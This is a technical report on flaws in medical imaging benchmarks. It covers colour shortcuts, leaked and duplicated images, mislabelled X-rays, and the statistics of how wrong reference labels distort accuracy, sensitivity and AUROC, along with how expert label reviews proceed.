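Ignatov and Malivenko tested how much the colours alone reveal by reducing each patch to its average red, green and blue. From these three numbers, a random forest (a simple classifier that combines many decision trees) assigned 53.8% of the test patches to the right class, against 11% for guessing. They then divided the range of each colour into 16 bands and counted the pixels in each band. This colour histogram has 48 numbers and gave 82.2%. Neither version includes the positions of the pixels, so scrambling the pixels of every patch at random would leave both results unchanged, although no pathologist could read the scrambled patches.

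EfficientNet-B0, a small neural network already trained to recognise everyday photographs, reached 97.7% after further training and beat every specialised system in the comparison. One of these, DeepCMorph, scored 97.0%. It is about 20 times as large, and its developers had first trained it to recognise the shapes of cells.

The table shows accuracy by class. The numbers of test patches follow from the class sizes in *Unifying Multiple Foundation Models for Advanced Computational Pathology* (2025) and in a follow-up study by Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues, *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* (2026).

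| Class | Test patches | Three colour averages | Colour histogram | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 1,338 | 75.2% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Background | 847 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Debris | 339 | 68.7% | 57.5% | 98.2% |
| Lymphocytes | 634 | 33.6% | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| Mucus | 1,035 | 44.1% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Smooth muscle | 592 | 33.8% | 55.2% | 99.2% |
| Normal lining | 741 | 30.5% | 60.5% | 97.6% |
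| Stroma around the cancer | 421 | 20.7% | 46.1% | 80.8% |
| Cancer | 1,233 | 48.6% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| All | 7,180 | 53.8% | 82.2% | 97.7% |

The corrupted patches explain little of the histogram's success, since it would still be right on about 81% of the remaining patches without the background and debris classes. Some of the colour differences are also real biology, because fat is pale and lymphocytes have large dark nuclei. But a system can get 82% on this benchmark without identifying a single cell, so a high score is weak evidence that it recognises tissue. EfficientNet-B0's 97.7% doesn't prove that it relies on a shortcut either, because it can use shapes as well as colours.

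Differences between the best systems are harder still to interpret. One percentage point of accuracy is 72 patches. Half of EfficientNet-B0's errors are in the stroma class, which makes up 6% of the test set, so a few dozen stroma patches can change which system ranks first.

Ignatov and Malivenko then damaged the test patches on purpose. When they recompressed them at a JPEG quality of 20%, DeepCMorph's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 88.1%, and EfficientNet-B0's from 97.7% to 96.0%. Shifting the colours also lowered DeepCMorph's accuracy more than EfficientNet-B0's. They conclude that large networks rely more on such superficial features. However, they had trained EfficientNet-B0 on patches with altered colours, blur and noise, which probably explains some of its resistance.

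### Later work on the same dataset

Rodrigues and colleagues tested the clipping hypothesis in May 2026, using a sample of 13,500 training patches and the original versions from before normalisation. They measured how strongly blue dominated each patch. In the published dataset, 2.3% of the debris patches were extremely blue, and in the worst one 99.85% of the pixels had the maximum blue value. None of the originals were extremely blue, and no debris patch became so when the researchers applied the Macenko method themselves. The damage therefore probably came from the settings or reference image that the dataset's makers used. The 2.3% cannot be compared directly with Ignatov and Malivenko's "almost half", which was a visual judgement of the test set.

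The researchers also repeated the colour-only test with a different simple classifier. It scored 82% on the original patches and between 77% and 81% after normalisation with six methods. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers split the sample at random by patch, so the classifier could learn from one part of a slide and be scored on another part of the same slide.

Rodrigues and colleagues partly disagree with the earlier paper about compression. They trained a classifier only on measurements of image distortion, and it classified 55% of the patches correctly. Its accuracy was 40% when they kept only the fine detail, where compression shows most, and 57% when they removed that detail. They conclude that compression is not the main clue to the class. That seems right, but 40% is still far better than guessing, so the fine detail does contain some information about the class.

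The training and test sets also have rather different distributions of shapes and textures, according to *Persistent Homology and Gabor Features Reveal Inconsistencies Between Widely Used Colorectal Cancer* (Brito-Pacheco, Ibadulla and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear which set is easier, because the abstract says both that the classes overlap more in the test set and that they are easier to separate there.

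A test on patches from another hospital gives some idea of the problems that the benchmark's own test set doesn't reveal. In *STARC-9*, Subramanian, Jeyaraj and colleagues (2025) took 18,000 patches from 20 slides at Stanford. A system trained on NCT-CRC-HE classified 79.6% of them correctly, while one trained on a smaller collection of stomach cancer patches classified 85.9% correctly. The Stanford team was presenting a competing dataset, whose nine classes include blood, which NCT-CRC-HE lacks, so damaged images may explain only part of the low score. *Unifying Multiple Foundation Models for Advanced Computational Pathology*, which appeared after the first critique, still reports scores on the official training and test sets.

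### The same mole in training and test

*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024; published in *Scientific Data* in 2025) reports leakage in DermaMNIST, meaning that images of the same case appear in both the training and the test set. DermaMNIST consists of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions from an older collection, HAM10000, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The photographs show only 7,470 different lesions, because doctors photographed many of them more than once, from other angles or at other magnifications. HAM10000 lists which photographs show the same lesion, but the makers of DermaMNIST did not use this when they split the collection, so 641 lesions had photographs in both the training and the test set.

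The list was incomplete. Abhishek and colleagues used a program that turns each image into a series of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers, and checked the 1,000 most similar pairs. They found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion under different identification numbers. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so probably few others remain.

They moved every leaked photograph into the training set. This shrank the test set from 2,005 photographs to 1,227, so nearly 40% of it had leaked. They also built an extended version, whose 1,511 test photographs come from a separate skin-image competition. The table gives the accuracy of two standard networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on each version.

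| Version | Training images | Test images | ResNet-18, 28 × 28 pixels | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,007 | 2,005 | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| Corrected | 8,215 | 1,227 | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Extended | 10,015 | 1,511 | 67.6% | 68.2% |

Accuracy went up after the correction, although removing leakage should lower it. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two rows, because both the training and the test photographs changed. The corrected version has 1,208 more training photographs, and the lesions that doctors photographed several times may have been harder to classify. Testing the same trained network with and without the leaked photographs in the test set would isolate the effect of leakage.

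The last column shows a separate fault. For their tests at 224 by 224 pixels, the makers of DermaMNIST enlarged the 28-pixel versions instead of resizing the 600 by 450 originals. Enlarging does not restore lost detail, and the larger network did no better than the smaller one. With photographs resized from the originals, the larger network did slightly better.

Leakage can also occur between datasets. Abhishek and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 706 of the 900 training images in the 2016 skin-lesion competition also appear in the 2017 and 2018 training sets. Anyone who trains on one year's data and tests on another's has to check for copies first.

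### Photographs from the web

Abhishek and colleagues found plants, animals, X-rays and microscope images in Fitzpatrick17k, the photograph collection whose labels come from atlas captions. The dataset doesn't mark these images as off-topic.

Copies were much more common. The similarity program gave 1,425 pairs a score above 0.95 (1 means identical), and a reviewer confirmed that 1,402 of them were duplicates. Some differed in crop or lighting, and others were mirror images or smaller copies. One group had ten versions of the same picture. Comparing the files byte by byte would have found none of these duplicates, since every file in the collection is unique. In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses. If both are in a test set, a system that gives them the same answer will be wrong on at least one.

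The dataset also came without a test set. Its makers used the same images to choose the best version of their system and to report its accuracy, which tends to overstate accuracy. Abhishek and colleagues removed the duplicates and off-topic images, which left 11,394 of the 16,577, and added a proper split. They then repeated the original experiments, which choose the test images in seven ways. Accuracy rose in four and fell in three. The largest fall, from 26.7% to 4.7%, was on photographs that a dermatologist had confirmed as clear examples of the disease. Abhishek and colleagues attribute this to duplicates and the missing test set, and say that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Duplicates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same experiments gave 24% on a random fifth of the cleaned collection, and clear examples should be easier.

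Scraped images can also contain shortcuts, which are features unrelated to the disease that a system can use to classify them. Abhishek and colleagues describe a study by Vega and others of a popular collection of monkeypox photographs gathered from websites. Vega's group covered the diseased skin with black rectangles, and a system trained on the covered images could still classify them accurately.

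### Checking the tags on X-rays

Software can find X-rays filed under the wrong body part by comparing each image with its tag. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* (Filice and Frantz, 2019) describes an early example, which distinguishes left from right with an AUROC of 0.999.

A team in Osaka has built a broader pair of checkers, described in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists reviewed the tags on several hundred thousand X-rays from two hospitals. They changed the body part on 3.9% of the images at one hospital and 12.8% at the other. At the first hospital, they also corrected the projection, the direction the beam travels through the body, on 3.3% of the chest X-rays. The beam usually enters from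 the back when the patient can stand. When the patient is in bed, it often enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger.

The first checker sorts X-rays into seven categories, including chest X-rays that cut off part of a lung. It was right on 98.5% of the images from a hospital that contributed no training images, and on 98.6% of the arm, hand and shoulder X-rays in MURA. The second checker identifies the projection of a chest X-ray, with 98.5% accuracy, and whether the image is upright, upside down or on its side. The paper reports the accuracy for orientation as over 99.9% in its results and 99.3% in its discussion. The team trained and tested both checkers only on X-rays of adults.

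These figures are high, but wrong tags are rare, so many alarms will be false. If 33 of 1,000 chest X-rays had the wrong projection tag, as at the first hospital, a checker that errs on 1.5% of images would flag nearly all 33. It would also flag about 15 correctly tagged images, so about three in ten alarms would be false. If only five tags were wrong, three in four alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more wrong tags.

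The checker's mistakes also follow a pattern. It sometimes mistook an X-ray for one taken from the front because the patient's heart was large, and mistook X-rays showing a strongly curved spine for side views. If a dataset's makers let the program overwrite the tags, the new errors would be concentrated among patients with enlarged hearts, whom a chest X-ray benchmark should represent correctly. Mitsuyama and colleagues recommend that a person review each flagged image.

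### What software can find and what a person has to decide

For most faults, software can produce a short list of suspects, and a person has to judge them.

| Fault | What software can detect | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable file | The file does not open | Whether the archive has a sound copy |
| Near duplicate | Two images with very similar content | Whether they show the same lesion, and which label is right |
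| Clipped brightness or colour | Many pixels at the maximum value | Whether the area really is white, like metal on an X-ray |
| Heavy compression | A high distortion score | Whether the image is damaged or just smooth |
| Wrong tag | A mismatch between tag and image | Which of the two is right |
| Off-topic image | An image unlike the rest | Whether the makers included it on purpose |
| Colour shortcut | A high score from colours alone | Whether the colours reflect disease or processing |

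No single measurement is reliable. In one visibly blue debris patch, only 8% of the pixels had the maximum blue value, so a search for clipped pixels could easily have missed it. Rodrigues and colleagues found that smooth patches tend to get worse distortion scores, so a filter based on the score alone could discard good images of smooth tissue. Similar images may also show different lesions. Among the 301st to 400th most similar pairs in HAM10000, 44 had different identification numbers, and only three of these were duplicates.

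The reviewer does not always have to be a doctor. Two people without specialist training could recognise copies in Fitzpatrick17k, and they agreed on 99.6% of the pairs. Deciding which of two conflicting diagnoses is correct takes a dermatologist, who would still have only the photograph to judge from. Abhishek and colleagues therefore deleted every group of copies with conflicting labels. This takes less work than relabelling, but it removes those cases from the benchmark.

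## How far can wrong labels move a reported score?

An auditor who knows roughly how many labels in a test set are wrong, and in which direction, can calculate how far they could move a score. If 2% of healthy patients are wrongly labeled as diseased, a system's measured sensitivity may fall by two percentage points or by sixty, depending on how rare the disease is.

### Wrong labels scattered at random

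Take a set of chest X-rays with two possible labels, "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", and suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, with chance alone deciding which. Let A be the system's true accuracy, the share of X-rays on which its answer is right. The system gets credit when its answer and the label are both right, which happens on a share A(1 − e) of the X-rays. It also gets credit when both are wrong, on a share (1 − A)e, because with only two possible answers two wrong ones always match. Together:

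observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

With 10% of the labels wrong, a system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A perfect system scores 90%, and one that guesses still scores 50%. An error rate of 10% is high, but wrong labels are not rare even in well-known data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found them in ten common test sets.

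The formula can also be written as A(1 − 2e) + e, so wrong labels multiply the gap between any two systems by 1 − 2e. At 10% wrong labels, systems with true accuracies of 95% and 92% score 86.0% and 83.6%, so a gap of 3 points becomes 2.4. The better system still leads on average, but chance differences in which X-rays the test set includes can more easily hide a smaller gap. Detecting a gap 0.8 times as large takes about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many X-rays. At 20% wrong labels, it takes about 2.8 times as many.

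Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for finding the better of two systems, a fixed number of unreliable labels is more useful spread over many cases than pooled into majority votes on fewer. Suppose radiologists can supply 3,000 labels, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If they label 3,000 X-rays once, the result separates two systems about as well as 1,920 perfectly labelled X-rays would. If they label 1,000 X-rays three times and take the majority, only 2.8% of the final labels are wrong (assuming the radiologists err independently), but the result separates the systems only about as well as 890 perfectly labelled X-rays would. Majority votes are better for estimating how accurate a single system is. A system that is 95% accurate would score 86% against the single labels and 92.5% against the majority labels.

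All this assumes that positive and negative labels are equally likely to be wrong. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and proves that a perfect system still gets the highest score, as long as errors depend only on the true class and the right label remains the most common one in every class. But wrong labels can still reverse the ranking of two imperfect systems. Suppose a test set has 500 patients with a disease and 500 without, and its labels come from reports that leave out a random 40% of the diseased cases. One system finds 475 of the diseased patients and correctly clears 400 of the healthy ones, so it is right on 875 of 1,000. Another finds 375 and clears 475, so it is right on 850. Scored against the labels, the better system gets 69.5% and the worse one 75.0%. An omission rate of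 40% is plausible, given how many enlarged hearts and devices Olatunji and colleagues found missing from report labels.

### Rare findings

For sensitivity and specificity, we need to treat the two kinds of label error separately. Let a and b be the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity, Se and Sp the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and p the prevalence. Assume for now that the system and the reference err independently, so that among patients with the same true state, a wrong label is equally likely whether the system gets the X-ray right or wrong.

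The positive labels then consist of a share p·a of all patients who have the disease and a share (1 − p)(1 − b) who do not. The system calls Se of the first group positive, and 1 − Sp of the second. Dividing the positive calls by the positive labels gives the sensitivity that the study will report, and the same reasoning on the negative labels gives the specificity. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive both:

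apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·a + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − b)] / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p)·Sp·b + p(1 − Se)(1 − a)] / [(1 − p)·b + p(1 − a)]

In this example, a system has 95% sensitivity and specificity, and the reference labels never miss the disease (a = 1) but mark 2% of healthy patients as diseased (b = 0.98). The system's apparent sensitivity falls from 93% at a prevalence of 50% to 35% at a prevalence of 1%.

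Among 10,000 X-rays at 1% prevalence, 100 patients have a pneumothorax and 9,900 do not. The reference labels are positive for all 100 and, wrongly, for 2% of the 9,900, which is 198. The system finds 95 of the real cases and, by chance, also calls about 10 of the 198 positive. It therefore matches about 105 of the 298 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity is about 35% instead of 95%.

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are wrong | Apparent sensitivity (true value 95%) | Apparent AUROC (true value 0.90) |
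|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 93% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 7% | 88% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 15% | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 28% | 70% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 66% | 35% | 0.63 |

AUROC normally doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does when labels are wrong. It compares pairs of patients, one labelled positive and one labelled negative. If the positive label is wrong, both patients are healthy, and the system can only rank them by chance. At 1% prevalence, this happens in two out of three pairs.

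Wrong labels can even make an imperfect system look more sensitive than a perfect one. At 1% prevalence, a perfect system would match only the 100 real cases among the 298 positive labels, for an apparent sensitivity of 34%. The imperfect system scores 35% because some of its false alarms fall on images wrongly labelled positive. Sensitivity alone is therefore not a reliable way to rank systems on a rare finding. Specificity ranks these two correctly, at 95% for the imperfect system and 100% for the perfect one.

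The labels in this example may well come from a language model. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated that case with 10,000 artificial patients, varying the sensitivity and specificity of both the language-model labels and the diagnostic systems between 90% and 100%, with 5,000 random trials for each combination. At 10% prevalence, labels with a specificity of 90% cut a perfect system's measured sensitivity to about 53%. (The abstract attaches that figure to a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% there.) Conversely, if 90% of patients have the disease and the labels miss a tenth of them, a perfect system's measured specificity falls to 53%. The paper recommends writing the language model's instructions to favour specificity for rare findings and sensitivity for common ones.

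The advice is sound, but the simulation is weak evidence about real benchmarks. Its trials nearly always gave scores that were too low. The paper presents this as a finding, but it follows from the assumption of independent errors, which the paper lists among its limitations. Subtil and colleagues show algebraically that under this assumption a useful system's apparent sensitivity can never exceed its true sensitivity. The simulation also tested no prevalence below 10%, where wrong labels distort scores most and where many findings on chest X-rays lie.

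High overall agreement does not protect a score from wrong labels. CT-RATE's original labels matched 97.6% of the expert labels taken from the same reports, but that figure is less reassuring for an abnormality that one patient in a hundred has. The labeller's false positive rate for that abnormality matters there, and an average over 18 findings doesn't show it.

One remedy is to label a case positive only if two references are both positive. Subtil and colleagues work with values typical of infectious diseases. The test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the two references each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the prevalence is 10%. Against a single reference, their formulas give the test an apparent sensitivity of 56%. This rises to 85% if a positive label needs both references, and drops to 49% if either one is enough. The apparent specificity stays between 85% and 88%.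 However, the benefit depends on the two references making errors independently. Two language models may both misread the same ambiguous sentence, in which case the second adds little.

Missed cases of a rare disease in the reference labels distort the scores far less than false positives do, if the misses are random. Suppose the reference labels include only 80 of the 100 pneumothoraces and no false positives. The system's measured sensitivity stays at 95%, and its measured specificity falls only from 95.0% to 94.8%. But radiologists do not miss cases at random. They miss faint ones, and the system probably does too. If all five of the system's misses were among the 20 cases missing from the reference labels, its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

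### When a system repeats the labels' mistakes

Even a few wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two systems if one system makes the same errors as the labels. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 50 of them mislabelled. System X is truly right on 950 cases and System Y on 920. X gives the same wrong answer as the label on 2 of the mislabelled cases and Y on 40, perhaps because Y's developers trained it on labels from the same source.

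| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right, of 1,000 | 950 | 920 |
| Matches the label on the 950 correctly labelled cases | 902 | 910 |
| Matches the label on the 50 mislabelled cases | 2 | 40 |
| Reported accuracy | 90.4% | 95.0% |

X looks 4.6 points worse than Y, although it is 3 points better. If the labels had been wrong at random, X would have scored about 90.5% and Y about 87.8%.

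A short formula covers both situations. If s is the share of all cases on which the system repeats a wrong label, then

observed accuracy = A − e + 2s

The reported accuracy is A − e + 2s, where A is the system's accuracy against correct labels, e is the share of cases with wrong labels, and s is the share of cases where the system repeats the wrong label. The share s counts twice because in those cases the system had no correct answer to lose and gains a point for a wrong one. For Y, this gives 0.92 − 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.95. When the label errors are random, s equals e(1 − A).

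Since s is between 0 and e, the true accuracy is always within e of the reported one. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a reported accuracy of 95% has a true accuracy between 90% and 100%. If one model leads another by more than 2e, which is 10 points here, wrong labels alone cannot be the cause. Few published leads are that large, and to judge a smaller one, the reader needs to know something about which cases have the wrong labels.

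In an experiment reported in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022), wrong labels reversed the ranking of two systems. The researchers used small everyday photographs in ten classes and gave 40% of them wrong labels, in both the training set and the validation set, with the chance of an error depending on the image. A system that had first learned from unlabelled pictures scored 46.5% against the faulty labels and 65.8% against the correct ones. A second system, trained with a method meant to withstand wrong labels, scored 45.9% and 69.9%. A developer with only the faulty labels would have chosen the first system, which was four points worse on the correct ones. The experiment shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Its error rate is far higher than one would expect in a test set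 labelled by radiologists, and a lead of 0.6 points would be too small to rely on anyway.

*Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* made the boxes that outline tartar on dental X-rays systematically too large or too small. It concluded that testing on faulty labels may hide the effects of training on faulty labels.

Sensitivity can move even further than accuracy. Subtil and colleagues add a term to the formula for errors that are not independent:

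[p·ξ + (1 − p)·ε] / [p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Here ξ and ε (the Greek letters xi and epsilon) measure how much more often the system and the reference are both positive than they would be by chance, ξ among diseased patients and ε among healthy ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, 198 of the 298 positive labels are wrong, and the system's true sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. If all 198 wrong labels are on skin folds, and the system also mistakes every fold for a pneumothorax, it matches 293 of the 298 labels and its measured sensitivity is 98%. If it mistakes none of the folds, and all its false alarms are on other X-rays, it matches 95 labels and its measured sensitivity is 32%.

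### Rechecking only the disagreements

Having experts review only the cases on which the system and the label disagree favours the system under test, though it saves the experts' scarce time. Statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

The two systems above show why. Y disagrees with the label on 50 cases, 40 times because Y is wrong and 10 times because the label is wrong. An infallible expert who reviews those 50 cases will correct 10 labels and raise Y's score to 96.0%. The expert never sees the 40 wrong labels that Y repeated, because the review covers only cases where Y and the label disagree. The same review for X corrects 48 labels and gives it a score of 95.2%, so Y still leads.

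Pooling the disagreements of several systems helps reviewers find more wrong labels. Reviewing every case where either X or Y disagrees with the label would catch at least 48 of the 50 wrong labels and bring each score within 0.2 points of its true value. This works only because X disagrees with wrong labels that Y reproduces. If every system had been trained on the same faulty labels, pooling would add little.

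The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes a better design, which applies the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. For Y, the experts would review the 50 disagreements and, say, 95 of the 950 agreements. They would expect to find about 4 wrong labels in that sample, which scales up to 40 among all 950 agreements, and would estimate Y's true accuracy at 92%. By chance they could easily find 2 or 6 instead, which would move the estimate up or down by two points. The 2003 draft of the guidance notes that the sample needed may be so large that it is simpler to test everything.

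Subtil and colleagues set out the case against discrepant analysis, but they also found it preferable in some scenarios, because a biased second look can still be closer to the truth than a very poor reference used alone.

### Correcting the score by formula

If someone has measured the reference's own error rates, a researcher can run the formulas backwards and recover the true sensitivity and specificity from the reported counts. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) derives the equations step by step, because its author could not check the derivations in earlier papers. They simplify to:

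true sensitivity = [both positive − (1 − b) × system positive] / [labelled positive − (1 − b) × all patients]

true specificity = [both negative − (1 − a) × system negative] / [labelled negative − (1 − a) × all patients]

"Both positive" is the number of patients whom the system and the reference both label positive, and the other terms are counts of the same kind. The subtractions remove the part that the reference's errors alone would produce.

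The paper works through an invented study of 110 patients. The reference labels 50 positive and 60 negative, and the new test agrees on 38 and 48 of them, so its raw sensitivity is 76% and its raw specificity is 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If those two rates are 75% and 90% instead, the same counts give 85% and 100%, though the specificity is 101.5% before rounding, which is impossible. A result above 100% means that the assumed error rates are off, that the errors are not independent, or that the sample is small enough for chance to matter. Results below 100% can also be wrong, but they lack this warning sign.

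As the paper points out, the correction works only if the reference's error rates are known and the errors are independent. Both conditions are hard to meet in medical imaging, and for rare findings, small departures from either are enough to ruin the result.

A small error in the reference's assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In the example of 10,000 X-rays at 1% prevalence, the system labels 590 patients positive, the reference labels 298 positive, and 105 are positive on both. With the reference's true specificity of 98.0%, the formula correctly gives a sensitivity of 95%. With 98.5% it gives 65%, and with 97.5% it gives an impossible 188%. To estimate the specificity to within half a percentage point, experts would have to confirm that about 3,100 patients are healthy, far more than most medical test sets contain.

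Then there is independence. If the system shared 15 of the reference's false alarms instead of the 10 expected by coincidence, the corrected sensitivity would come out at 100% instead of 95%, and with 20 it would be about 105%. The correction mistakes every extra shared error for skill. It can only raise a score that is already too high, and never lowers it, because it was built on the premise that an imperfect reference makes systems look worse than they are. That makes it attractive to developers. (The author of the 2022 paper works for GE HealthCare, which makes scanners and imaging agents, and wrote it after a study of a brain scan for dementia had used clinical criteria with known error rates as the reference.)

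Independence is plausible when the two methods work differently, such as a blood test and an autopsy. The FDA doubts this in its draft even for laboratory tests, since manufacturers often design a new test to measure the same substance as the old one. Independence is even more doubtful when an AI system and a radiologist look at the same X-ray, because neither can see a lesion that does not show up on it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference was a reading of the same image that the system saw, or the reviewers could not establish what it was.

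### Estimating accuracy with no reference at all

Latent class models dispense with the reference standard. The researcher collects the results of several imperfect tests on the same patients and assumes that the patients fall into two hidden groups, diseased and healthy. A computer then looks for the prevalence and the error rates that best explain the pattern of results. With three tests, for example, the share of patients who are positive on all three should be

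p·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results. Their shares add up to 1, so only seven are independent, exactly enough to solve for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests give three independent shares, too few for five unknowns. Even with three tests, the equations have two solutions, and the researcher has to choose one by assuming that each test is positive more often in diseased patients than in healthy ones.

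The products in the formula are valid only if the tests err independently within each hidden group. Subtil and colleagues show that the method gives unbiased answers when this condition holds. When it doesn't, the model counts any agreement between the tests as evidence that they are accurate. Suppose three radiologists read the X-rays from the study of blunt chest injuries, in which more than half the cases had a pneumothorax that showed only on CT. All three would answer "no" for most of the patients with these hidden injuries, so the model would put those patients in the healthy group and estimate a high sensitivity for all three readers. Its diseased group would be the patients whose pneumothorax is visible on an X-ray, and a system scored against it could miss all the rest without lowering its score.

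With only three tests, the simplest model cannot detect this problem, because fitting it uses up all the information in the results. More tests leave some information for checking the model, and statisticians have built models that allow for shared errors. But Subtil and colleagues cite a study by Albert and Dodd which found that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as CT scans for some of the patients.

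When no acceptable reference exists or can be constructed, the FDA recommends that developers report the same percentages as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", along with the full table of counts and a description of the comparison method. The new names stop readers from taking 35% agreement with faulty labels to mean that the system misses two pneumothoraces in three.

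## How does an expert review of a test set proceed, step by step?

The formulas for correcting a score need the labels' error rate, which experts measure by looking at the cases again. A full review has eight steps. The team freezes the data, defines each category, decides what the reviewers may see, trains them on examples, collects independent readings, settles disagreements, decides what to do with each faulty item and publishes the changes. An invented example is a hospital that wants to publish 1,000 chest X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax".

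### Preparing the data and the reviewers

Freezing means saving a copy of the images and labels that nobody may edit, with a version number. Otherwise two groups can review different data under the same name. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a text benchmark in which a system reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. The benchmark's makers released versions 1.1 and 1.2 as the audit was finishing. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues state that they audited version 1.0, so readers know which labels the findings apply to.

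The definitions have to be tight enough for two readers to apply them in the same way. The hospital must decide whether a thin rim of air counts as a pneumothorax, and whether a patient with a chest drain and no visible air still has one. Some boundaries are easy to write down. In the Radiological Society of North America's chest X-ray benchmark, a spot in the lung is a nodule if it is up to 3 cm across and a mass if it is larger. For cases that are hard to define, *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) suggests adding "in-between" labels, so that the team can work on those cases separately. Without such a label, an unsure reader has to guess, and the team can't tell the guess from a confident answer.

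The information reviewers should see depends on the benchmark's purpose. The five radiologists who labelled CheXpert's test set saw only the X-rays, without reports or patient histories, as *VisualCheXbert* notes. That is fair to a system that also gets only the X-ray, but it limits the labels to what an X-ray can show. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a study in which five radiologists read the same X-rays twice, five months apart. Their accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. A later CT scan can help far more than clinical information.

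A workable rule is to show reviewers the evidence about the patient and hide other people's opinions, including the current label, any AI output and the other reviewers' answers. File names can also reveal the label, so researchers renamed the files when they rechecked the CAMELYON pathology slides. The original radiology report is harder to handle because it contains both evidence and opinion. The hospital could pass on the patient's history and hold back the radiologist's conclusion.

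Reviewers then practise on a few dozen cases with known answers, because a written definition alone does not seem to be enough. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors that broke the task's definitions, even though a tutorial had explained those definitions and every screen repeated them. The review team also mixes a few more cases with known answers into the real review, unannounced, to measure how many errors each reviewer catches.

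### Independent readings and disagreements

At least two reviewers read each X-ray independently. They view the X-rays in random order because people tend to reuse labels they have recently given.

Breast screening, where two readers examine every mammogram, gives the clearest reason for reviewers to work alone. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, hiding the decision made practically no difference. The study was not randomised, so other differences between screening centres may explain part of the gap.

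Independent readers often disagree. Brady describes three experienced radiologists who reread 60 abdominal CT scans without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

The team can settle disagreements by a vote, a discussion or a more senior reader. The senior reader should probably judge the case alone first and then read the others' reasons. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts checking text for factual errors sometimes found none at first, then marked one after reading earlier comments. Some of these changes may be deference, so both answers are worth recording.

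### "Is this label clearly wrong?" or "What is the diagnosis?"

The reviewer can see the existing label and keep it unless there is a good case against it, as in Gröger and colleagues' audit of skin photographs. Alternatively, the reviewer can give a diagnosis without seeing the label, and the team then compares the diagnosis with the label.

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 labels are wrong. If a reviewer is asked the first question, they might flag 60% of the wrong labels and 1% of the correct ones. If the same reviewer is asked the second question, they might contradict 90% of the wrong labels, but also 10% of the correct ones, because radiologists often disagree.

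| | "Is this label clearly wrong?" | "What is the diagnosis?" (label hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged, of 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Correct labels flagged, of 950 | about 10 | 95 |
| Share of all labels flagged | 4% | 14% |

The true error rate is 5%, so the first question finds too few errors and the second too many. If d is the share of wrong labels that a reviewer flags and f the share of correct labels, then

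true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

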